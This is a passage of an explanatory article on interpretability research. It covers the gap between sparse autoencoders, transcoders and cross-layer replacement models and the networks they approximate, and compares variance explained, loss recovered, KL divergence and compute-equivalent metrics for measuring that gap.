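# The gap between replacement models and the neural networks they are said to explain

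## What is a replacement model, and what does it replace?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, step by step, how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. In much of the recent work on language models, researchers train a second model that approximates parts of the network, using units that people can label more easily than the network's own, and then study the second model. In one well-known example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to study how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In their diagram of the computation, units that respond to Dallas activate units for Texas, and these, together with units for "capital", raise the probability of "Austin". On this account,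 Haiku takes two internal steps (Dallas to Texas, Texas to Austin) and also uses a more direct shortcut.

The units in that diagram belong to a replacement model rather than to Haiku itself. The replacement model is a version of Haiku in which a separately trained approximation with 30 million units stands in for some of the original parts. Lindsey and colleagues write that the diagram shows the replacement model doing multi-step reasoning, and they treat it as a source of hypotheses about Haiku, which they tested by altering activity inside Haiku. When they suppressed the Texas units and switched on units for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". How much researchers can learn about the original network from such a diagram depends on which parts they replaced, and with what.

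### The parts of a transformer

Haiku is a transformer, the usual design for language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and its output is a probability for every possible next token. For each token in the text it maintains a long list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream, and every layer changes that vector twice. First an attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens; the attention pattern is the set of weights that fixes how much comes from where. Then an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") processes the vector at each token separately. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, leaving out the token index, layer $l$ computes

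$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. Each layer adds its result to what is already there. The residual stream at any depth is therefore a plain sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers before it, which turns out to matter a good deal for tracing.

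The neurons are in the MLP layers. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged), and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the layer's output. Activations are the numbers a network computes on a particular input, whether the values of single neurons or whole vectors. After training, the weights stay the same for every input.

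Two measures of a network's output come up constantly. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text, so lower is better. KL divergence compares two sets of predictions with each other:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence between the original network's probabilities $P$ and an altered copy's probabilities $Q$ is zero only when both assign the same probability to every token. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it can stay the same when the other probabilities change.

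### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The earliest work on the insides of neural networks studied neurons, which seem like the natural thing to study. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things with no apparent connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. We learn rather little about what the network is doing from knowing that this neuron is active.

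The leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On this view, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and need not line up with any one neuron. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are almost perpendicular, so a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. The drawback is interference, since an active concept also registers faintly along every direction that overlaps its own. If each concept is rare, overlapping ones are seldom active together and interference stays low. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important.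 As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, along overlapping directions. The demonstration shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

If superposition is common, a neuron is almost bound to respond to a mixture of features, so it makes sense to look for the features' directions instead. All the architectures below are motivated by this idea. But superposition is not the only possible explanation for mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for one input only, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training would favour the mixed neuron even without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi,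 Li and colleagues (2026), points out that perfectly perpendicular directions also produce polysemantic neurons if they are at an angle to the neurons' axes. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputed the premise itself, arguing that the field had misread its early evidence and that most neurons in current models are interpretable as they are.

### Sparse autoencoders

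A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is trained to reconstruct a vector of activations using a large set of units, called features, of which only a few may be active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, another Anthropic model. The largest had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token.

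The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up one vector per feature, each scaled by that activity:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W^{\text{enc}}_{i}\cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_{i}$$

Here $x$ is the true activation, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction, and $W^{\text{dec}}_{i}$ the direction belonging to feature $i$. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the following loss small on average:

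$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W^{\text{dec}}_{i}\|_2$$

The squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ measures how bad the reconstruction is. The other term charges for activity, which pushes most features to zero on most inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the price. (The length of the decoder vector appears in the charge because otherwise training could make every $f_i$ tiny and every decoder vector huge, and get the same reconstruction almost free.)

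An SAE trained with this penalty gives up some accuracy to use fewer active features, even when it has enough features. Suppose a feature's direction has length one and is perpendicular to all the others, and the true activation extends a distance $r$ along it. The best value of $f$ minimizes $(r-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = r - \lambda/2$. Every active feature is therefore too weak by $\lambda/2$, and a concept whose strength is below $\lambda/2$ does not appear at all. Real features overlap, which complicates the arithmetic, but the penalty still weakens them.

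### Transcoders, and why they made circuits easier to trace

A transcoder has the same two-part build and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the output of that layer:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1$$

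The vector $z(x)$ holds the feature activations, and $\|z(x)\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values. A transcoder is in effect a much wider MLP layer in which few units are active at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found the features about as interpretable as those of SAEs. In a blind comparison on one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

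The gain was in tracing circuits, the chains of units through which a network produces a behaviour. Suppose a researcher has an SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, and wants to know how an early feature influences a late one. The influence passes through the layer's neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and an SAE feature typically involves many neurons at once. The researcher can measure the influence on one input, but it changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an early feature for Polish surnames that helps to activate a later feature. From a measurement on one sentence, the researcher can't tell whether English surnames would have worked just as well, or whether the later feature is sometimes inactive when the Polish one is active.

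With transcoders, the step through the MLP becomes a step through a handful of features. The decoder of an early feature adds a vector to the residual stream, and because the stream is a sum, that vector is still there as a separate term when the encoder of a later feature takes its weighted sum. The direct contribution of feature $i$ in layer $l$ to feature $i'$ in a later layer $l'$, at the same token, is

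$$z_i^{(l)}(x)\;\big(d_i^{(l)} \cdot e_{i'}^{(l')}\big)$$

where $d$ is the early feature's decoder vector and $e$ the later one's encoder vector. Only $z$ depends on the input. The product in brackets follows from the weights, so researchers can compute it once, before running any text at all. Contributions that travel between tokens by way of attention need an extra factor for the attention pattern.

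This is a real simplification, but it has two limits. First, the product in brackets is a fact about the transcoders' weights, and it describes the original MLP layers only to the extent that the transcoders represent them accurately. Second, a large product doesn't guarantee that the connection ever matters. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the Dallas diagram, found large weights between features that are never active together. Most of the connections made sense only after the paper added statistics about which features occur together.

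### Cross-layer transcoders

The Dallas diagram rests on a further variant, the cross-layer transcoder or CLT. Each of its features takes input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ for the true output of the MLP there, Ameisen and colleagues define

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

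JumpReLU passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives zero. The sum means that features from layers 1 to 9, say, all help to predict the output of the MLP in layer 9. All the layers train together, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

in which $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ strings together all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $c$ is a constant. The function tanh levels off at one. A strongly active feature therefore costs hardly more than a moderately active one, and the penalty comes closer to counting active features than to taxing their strength.

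CLTs produce shorter diagrams. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step path in which every step was a feature for Copenhagen. The CLT reduced this path to features in layer 1 that wrote directly to the later layers. The shorter diagram is far easier to read, but that doesn't show that the original network works the same way.

### The part left over

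None of these models reconstructs its target perfectly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the shortfall into the description of the network:

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon(x)$$

The activation equals the reconstruction plus the error. For a transcoder, the same equation is $\text{MLP}(x) = \text{TC}(x) + \varepsilon(x)$. The identity is exact only because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever remains after subtracting the reconstruction. It would also hold for a useless SAE that always returned zero, with $\varepsilon(x) = x$. The identity is useful because researchers can keep $\varepsilon$ in the computation as a separate term and measure how much of a result depends on it. The error is a full vector that changes with every token and has no label. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small open model, it accounted for between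 1 and 15 percent of the variance in the activations.

### Beside the network, in one place, or everywhere

What the error does depends on how researchers use the learned model, and there are three uses that are easy to confuse.

The mildest use of an SAE is to read features from a network without changing how it runs. Strictly speaking, this involves no replacement model. The SAE takes a copy of the network's activations and turns it into a list of active features. Templeton and colleagues found their Golden Gate Bridge feature this way, by looking at the texts on which it was most active. The list may be incomplete or its labels wrong, but the SAE's omissions can't affect the network's output because nothing flows back from the SAE into the network.

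Splicing one reconstruction into the network goes further. Dunefsky and colleagues measured each original network's loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text, then replaced one MLP layer with a transcoder and compared the loss on the same text. For scale, they also measured the loss with that layer's output fixed at its average. The reconstruction error now affects the later layers, because they receive $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$. Every other layer is still the original, so the transcoder gets exactly the kind of input it was trained on.

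That stops being true when researchers replace every MLP layer at once, as Ameisen and colleagues do to build a replacement model in the full sense. The attention layers stay and compute as usual. From the first replaced layer onward, the CLT's own errors shift the residual stream it works on, giving it a kind of input it was not trained on, and the errors can compound from layer to layer. With their largest CLT for an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the prompts. (To exclude trivial prompts, they kept only those that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence.) A low error at one layer therefore does not guarantee that the whole model will match the original. The Dallas diagram comes from a local replacement model, which is built for one prompt. It adds the errors back and holds the attention patterns at their original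 values so that the output agrees exactly with the original's.

### Two different gaps

Reconstruction error is the gap that researchers can measure directly, by subtracting the reconstructed vector from the original. They can usually shrink it by using a larger dictionary of features.

The other gap is that a transcoder may produce the right output by different steps from the original network, which leaves no error to measure. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to different sorting algorithms putting the same list in the same order. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement computes its outputs in the same way as the original network. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even zero error on the training data would not establish it, because the CLT might still have learned a different function that agrees with the MLPs on familiar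 text but departs from them elsewhere.

Olah traces the problem to the move from SAEs to transcoders, and thinks researchers, Olah included, underestimated how large a change it was. An SAE describes what a vector contains. If the features are clear and account for the activations, the description is valid, even if it makes the computation awkward to follow. A transcoder replaces the computation itself, so it can produce the right output through a different mechanism from the network's. Having to match the network layer by layer reduces this risk somewhat, because a transcoder with a single nonlinear step between the true input and the true output can't differ much from the original computation.

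A CLT is less constrained, because a feature in layer 1 can directly supply part of layer 9's output. On the Copenhagen prompt, features for Copenhagen in the per-layer version activate one for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforce each other through the layers. The CLT's diagram shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original network does work in this back-and-forth way, the CLT is unfaithful to it, even though the reconstruction error could be very small.

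## Which number shows the gap better: variance explained or the loss after splicing?

The reconstruction error is a separate vector for every token, so researchers summarize millions of these vectors in one or two numbers. Some calculate how much of the variance in the true activations the reconstruction captures. Others splice the reconstruction into the network and measure how much worse its predictions become. The two measures can give very different results, and in several experiments the method that did better on one did worse on the other.

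### The formulas

Variance explained compares the squared error with that of a trivial reconstruction, which gives the average activation $\bar{x}$ for every token:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \text{FVU} = 1 - \text{EV}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores one, and a reconstruction only as accurate as always predicting the mean of $x$ scores zero. Anything worse scores below zero (an FVU above one). For a transcoder, the true output of the MLP layer replaces $x$.

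The other measures need the rest of the network. Write $\text{CE}(x)$ for the original network's average cross-entropy loss on some text, and $\text{CE}(\hat{x})$ for its loss after splicing. The simplest measure is the raw increase:

$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(t^*)}{\hat{P}(t^*)}\right]$$

Here $t^*$ is the token that actually came next, and $P$ and $\hat{P}$ are the probabilities before and after splicing. The KL divergence between $P$ and $\hat{P}$ averages the same log ratio over all possible next tokens, weighted by $P$. The difference matters because splicing can improve some predictions by luck. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and splicing lowers the correct token's probability from 0.5 to 0.25 in one context and raises it from 0.25 to 0.5 in another. The average loss increase is zero, but the average KL divergence is about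 0.14 because both predictions changed. So KL is the better measure of agreement with the original network, while the loss increase measures how much predictive ability was lost.

Many papers rescale the loss increase into a percentage called loss recovered. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

$$\text{LR} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x)}{\text{CE}(0) - \text{CE}(x)}$$

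where $\text{CE}(0)$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation, an operation known as zero ablation. An SAE that always returns zeros scores 0 percent and a perfect one scores 100. Other researchers put the average activation in place of the zeros (mean ablation), which gives a different scale under the same name.

None of these numbers means much without L0, the average number of active features:

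$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\{i : f_i(x) > 0\}\big|$$

L0 shows how many active features the reconstruction uses, but it doesn't measure the gap. A researcher who gives up on sparsity can trivially get a perfect reconstruction by using the network's own coordinates.

### High variance, no effect

The squared error does not depend on how later layers use the activation, which can make it very misleading. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. $x_1$ has variance 99, but later layers do not use it. $x_2$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so its variance is 1, and it determines whether the next token is "yes" or "no". The original network predicts this token with zero loss.

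A reconstruction that copies $x_1$ exactly and sets $x_2$ to its average, zero, explains 99 percent of the variance. But the network now has no information about the answer. If it assigns each token a probability of one half, its loss rises to $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Deleting the whole activation would raise the loss to the same value, so the loss recovered is 0 percent. A reconstruction that copies $x_2$ and drops $x_1$ explains 1 percent of the variance and recovers 100 percent of the loss.

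Real networks are less extreme, but they contain directions of both kinds. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found something close to $x_1$ in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Before layer 10, the direction along which activations vary most nearly matches the direction of some extreme values at the first token of each text. At all later tokens, Braun and colleagues replaced the component along this direction with a value taken from a different text. This barely changed the predictions, with a KL divergence of 0.01, less than for any other of the 30 highest-variance directions. Yet a standard SAE had a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's outputs had two features in the same region. A standard SAE can therefore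 use a fair part of its dictionary to represent variation that hardly affects the network's predictions.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the opposite case in a 2026 report, which Shi and colleagues review in their survey. They split each of a set of vectors that represent concepts into two components. One was a sparse combination of directions chosen for their effect on the words the model later produces, and it held a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When they swapped this component for that of another concept, in a task that asked the model to name a member of a category, the other concept appeared among the top five outputs in 59 percent of trials. When they swapped the much larger remainder instead, the other concept appeared there in 5 percent. Some advantage was expected because they had chosen the directions for their influence on outputs, but it is surprising that the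 influential component held so little of the variance. The models are proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

### Why 98 percent can be a poor score

Loss recovered avoids the problem with $x_1$ and $x_2$, but it has a problem of its own, which is the denominator. The numbers in this example are illustrative. An original network has a loss of 2.00. Splicing in an SAE raises it to 2.20. Zero ablation at the same place gives 12.0, and mean ablation gives 7.0. Then

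$$1 - \frac{2.20-2.00}{12.0-2.00} = 98\%, \qquad 1 - \frac{2.20-2.00}{7.0-2.00} = 96\%$$

The SAE is the same and so is the damage, but the shortfall has doubled from 2 percent to 4 because of the baseline.

The larger problem is that both scores sound excellent. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}000$, about 10.8, so in this example the network with zeros in it, which has a loss of 12.0, does worse than guessing. Almost any model that has learned something looks good against that baseline. A much weaker language model with a loss of 3.00 would score 90 percent on the same scale.

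*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that zeroing the residual stream causes such a high loss that even a reconstruction that explains the network's behaviour very poorly can get a high score by comparison. Its GPT-4 autoencoder scores 98.2 percent, although splicing it in leaves GPT-4 with the loss of a model trained on a tenth of the compute.

Researchers have also debated the zero baseline online, where its users defend it only mildly. They say that it keeps new results comparable with older ones and that it is easy to explain, whereas a mean baseline requires them to specify which text the mean came from. Their best argument is that when two SAEs sit at the same place in the same network, changing the baseline only rescales the scores, so the SAE with the lower spliced loss scores better under any baseline. They are right, so a paper can safely use loss recovered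 to rank two architectures, but the ranking doesn't help a reader who wants to know how large the gap is.

Mean ablation does less damage than zero ablation, so it gives a lower percentage of loss recovered. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues discuss, argue for it. But the percentage still depends on which part of the model the researcher ablates. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a large open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, notes that mean-ablating the residual stream does far more harm than mean-ablating one layer. The residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed, while a single MLP or attention layer only adds to it. This probably also explains why residual-stream SAEs raise the loss more than MLP and attention SAEs do, since a small error in the whole sum can raise the loss more than a fairly large error in one of its terms.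 A loss recovered of 95 percent may therefore mean very different amounts of damage at an MLP layer and in the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* avoids the ablation baseline by using the raw loss increase as its main measure and FVU as a secondary one.

Another option is to use a trivial predictor as the baseline, such as one based only on how common each token is or which token tends to follow which. This baseline doesn't depend on where the SAE is inserted. But the scale is still linear, which is an odd fit for language-model loss, where the last few hundredths are the hardest to gain.

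### Measuring the damage in training compute

The alternative that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposes is to ask how much compute it would take to train an ordinary language model with the same loss as the spliced one. In the illustration, suppose that loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, so that $\text{CE} \propto C^{-0.05}$. Then

$$\frac{C_{\text{spliced}}}{C_{\text{original}}} = \left(\frac{2.20}{2.00}\right)^{-1/0.05} = 1.1^{-20} \approx 0.15$$

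The SAE that recovered 98 percent of the loss leaves the spliced network performing like one trained with about 15 percent of the compute. By the same formula, the weak model with a loss of 3.00, which scored 90 percent, performs like one trained with 0.03 percent.

The compute measure also shows why the raw increase in loss is hard to interpret without the original loss. Going from 4.5 to 5.0 and from 1.5 to 2.0 are both increases of 0.5, but under the same power law, the first is equivalent to cutting training compute to about 12 percent of the original, and the second to about 0.3 percent. Better models have lower losses, so the same increase is a bigger setback for them.

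KL divergence has the same problem. Some researchers argue that a given KL divergence may correspond to far more lost structure in a large model than in a small one, because a few surviving mechanisms could be enough to get the most common predictions roughly right. This is plausible, though nobody can yet measure how much structure was lost.

The practical objection to the compute measure is that a researcher can't calculate it from the SAE and the network alone. It also requires the losses of smaller models trained in the same way, or a scaling curve precise enough to give an answer. Defenders of the measure reply that small models take little compute to train compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them. This is a fair reply where such a family exists, but the result still depends heavily on assumptions about the curve. In the illustration, the loss increase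 of 0.20 gives 15 percent with an exponent of 0.05, but 39 percent with an exponent of 0.1. If the exponent is 0.05 but half of the original loss of 2.00 is unpredictability in the text that no model could remove, the power law applies only to the other half, and the ratio is $1.2^{-20}$, or 2.6 percent.

No reconstruction measure can be compared directly across sites, because different parts of a network hold different amounts of important information. Critics also raise this problem against the compute figure, since splicing in an attention SAE raises the loss less than splicing in a residual-stream SAE. Researchers can rescale the compute figure to correct for this, as they can any other measure.

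Another objection is that loss on general text may be the wrong measure for comparing a spliced large model with a smaller intact one. The two can have the same loss and fail on different things. Suppose an SAE preserved 80 percent of a large model's success on programming problems, and the next smaller model managed only half the large one's success. The SAE would then have captured something the smaller model lacks, whatever its score on web text. Skeptics of this argument expect keeping 80 percent of the success on a hard task to be much harder than recovering 80 percent of the loss on web text. Researchers could easily test this more often by running spliced networks on ordinary benchmarks.

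The compute equivalent rests on loose assumptions, but it is a useful rough translation because it shows that 98 percent is less complete than it sounds. It is too imprecise to rank two similar SAEs.

### Training on the outputs directly

If the loss after splicing matters more than squared error, then it seems natural to train for it. Braun and colleagues did so with what they call end-to-end SAEs. The SAE's reconstruction goes into the frozen network, and training adjusts the SAE to bring the resulting outputs $\hat{y}$ close to the original outputs $y$:

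$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \varphi\sum_i f_i(x)$$

This loss does not include the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. On GPT-2 small, end-to-end SAEs caused less than 45 percent of the loss increase that standard SAEs with the same L0 caused. Giving the standard SAEs a larger dictionary or twice the training data did not noticeably close the gap. Part of what a standard SAE learns must therefore contribute little to the network's predictions.

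The drawback shows up in the later layers. With the outputs as the only target, the SAE is free to reach them by any route, and the activations in every later layer were much further from the original ones than with a standard SAE. An end-to-end SAE might, for instance, exploit a transformation in a later layer that the network normally uses for something else. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a version that also has to keep the activations of the later layers close to the original:

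$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\big\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\big\|^2$$

Here $l$ is the layer with the SAE, $L$ the number of layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the SAE. They compared three SAEs at layer 6 with similar loss increases:

| Training target | L0 | Loss increase | Length of reconstruction, relative to the true activation |
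|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 69.4 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| The outputs | 27.5 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| The outputs and later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The right-hand column, which leaves out the first token, helps to show why variance explained and loss can give different results. The end-to-end SAE returns vectors less than a third as long as the real ones. A vector with exactly the right direction and 0.31 times the right length would have an FVU of $(1-0.31)^2$, or 0.48, if the average activation is zero. But the network normalizes the residual stream before each layer reads it, which undoes much of the shrinkage. The end-to-end SAE's directions were also less accurate than the standard SAE's, and correcting for length improved the variance explained without changing the ranking.

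Training with the later activations as an extra target kept most of the gain in sparsity and brought the later layers back to about the standard SAE's accuracy. When Braun and colleagues trained purely end-to-end SAEs twice from different random starting points, the two runs produced quite different features, although each preserved the outputs about equally well. Features from standard SAEs and from those trained with the extra target were much more consistent between runs. If several unrelated sets of features all give the right outputs, those outputs are weak evidence for any one set. End-to-end training also took two to three and a half times as long.

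Much of the benefit can be had with less compute. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added KL divergence to the objective only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. This shrank the loss gap by 20 to 50 percent. Applying a simple linear map after a finished SAE achieved about 60 percent of the same improvement, and combining the map with fine-tuning was barely better than fine-tuning alone. Karvonen concludes that standard SAEs share an error that is easy to correct. Presumably, then, part of the loss increase in published SAEs reflects poor calibration rather than missing concepts, but readers can't determine how much from the raw loss alone.

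Karvonen also fine-tuned with KL divergence alone. The final loss was virtually the same as with both targets, but the squared error was significantly worse. So two SAEs from the same starting point can have nearly equal losses and clearly different variance explained, and a paper that reported only the loss would not show the difference.

The loss after splicing also doesn't show how useful the features are. SAEs that Karvonen trained end to end from the start matched the others on loss but did notably worse on several tests in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because two of the tests measure how precisely a researcher can remove a concept by deleting features, and Shi and colleagues report that Chanin audited these tests and advises against using either. On one of them, a dictionary made of true features with their exact strengths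 ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Karvonen also acknowledges that end-to-end features could be closer to the network's real computation but harder for people to interpret.

### Neurons that win on KL and lose on variance

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with the network's own neurons and found that the two kinds of measure disagreed especially clearly. They use FVU to measure reconstruction, meaning how well a substitute matches each MLP layer's output, and KL divergence to measure replacement, meaning how well the network predicts with the substitutes in place.

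Their substitute for a transcoder was the MLP layer itself with most of its neurons switched off. For each token they kept only the few dozen most strongly active neurons. On Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, this crude pruning did badly on both counts, with a high KL divergence and an FVU above one. They then trained a linear map $W$ to correct the pruned output $y$:

$$\hat{y} = W y + b$$

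With this correction, the KL divergence fell below that of published transcoders, while the FVU stayed substantially higher than theirs. Adding more terms to the correction, such as a direct linear path from the layer's input, lowered the FVU further but did not change the KL. The pattern held across the other models Shabalin and Piotrowski tried. They infer that some of the structure transcoders capture improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

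The inference fits what Braun and colleagues found with their unused direction, but the comparison was not quite even. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction on a mixture of FVU and KL, which included the measure on which it did better, but they scored the published transcoders without a correction. The obvious control is to put the same kind of map after each transcoder and train it in the same way, since a linear map after an SAE gave Karvonen a good part of the benefit of output-based training. Until somebody does this, the result is good evidence that FVU and KL can rank two methods in opposite orders, but weaker evidence that neurons make the better replacement.

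### A good score without the true features

Researchers often take a high score on either measure as a sign that the SAE has found the features the network uses. They can't check this on a real network, because nobody has a list of its true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding a random selection of them, 20 on average, at varying strengths. Then they trained SAEs with 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

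A true direction counted as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (one means the same direction, zero means perpendicular). Three common types of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) each explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9 percent. It keeps a fixed number of features on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch.

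In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. Variance explained rose to 0.71 for all four types of SAE. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. TopK thus found about five times as many true features as the other types, even though all four had the same variance explained.

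Korznikov and colleagues say that researchers would usually regard an explained variance of 0.67 as reasonably strong. But the artificial data contain no noise, so the true directions with their true strengths would explain all of the variance, and these SAEs missed a third of it. The experiment shows that an SAE can get a middling score while failing almost completely to find the true features. It doesn't show whether an SAE could explain 99 percent of the variance in such data with the wrong features. The data also lack the correlations between features that real text would produce.

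Korznikov and colleagues used real activations to compare fully trained SAEs with SAEs in which some weights had to stay at or near their random starting values. In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, a fully trained BatchTopK SAE explained 0.85 of the variance. An SAE with random, fixed decoder directions explained 0.57, and one whose decoder directions could move slightly, keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting point, explained 0.79. The loss and the KL divergence after splicing did not separate the SAEs more sharply. On these two measures, the SAE with slightly movable directions came close to fully trained SAEs of the older ReLU type, and sometimes beat them.

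The "slightly movable" SAE can still learn a good deal, though, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to a random starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting direction. Under a tighter limit of 0.95, the variance explained fell to 0.69. Shi and colleagues also note that training could adjust the remaining weights in all the handicapped SAEs. However, variance explained separated trained from handicapped SAEs more reliably than the tests of usefulness did. The difference was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons, against 21 of 30 for a test of whether single features detect named concepts.

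The loss has failed a similar check. For networks trained on chess and Othello, researchers know which facts about the board a good dictionary should contain. Shi and colleagues report that one type of SAE scored higher than another on loss recovered but did the same or worse at representing the state of the board. Both kinds of number therefore measure how much is missing from the activations or the predictions, not whether the features are real.

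### What each number is good for, and what to report

Variance explained has the advantage of being local, so it requires no ablation baseline and no knowledge of the later layers. It also includes errors that don't matter on the test text but might matter elsewhere. If the reconstruction is exact, every later computation is right on any task, whereas correct outputs on a test text don't guarantee correct activations. The measure is also precise, and in Chanin's audit, reconstruction scores were the best at telling SAEs apart. It still depends on the text, because it averages over activations from a particular collection, and a few extreme activations can dominate that average. It therefore matters whether the average includes the first tokens of each text; Shabalin and Piotrowski leave out the first two.

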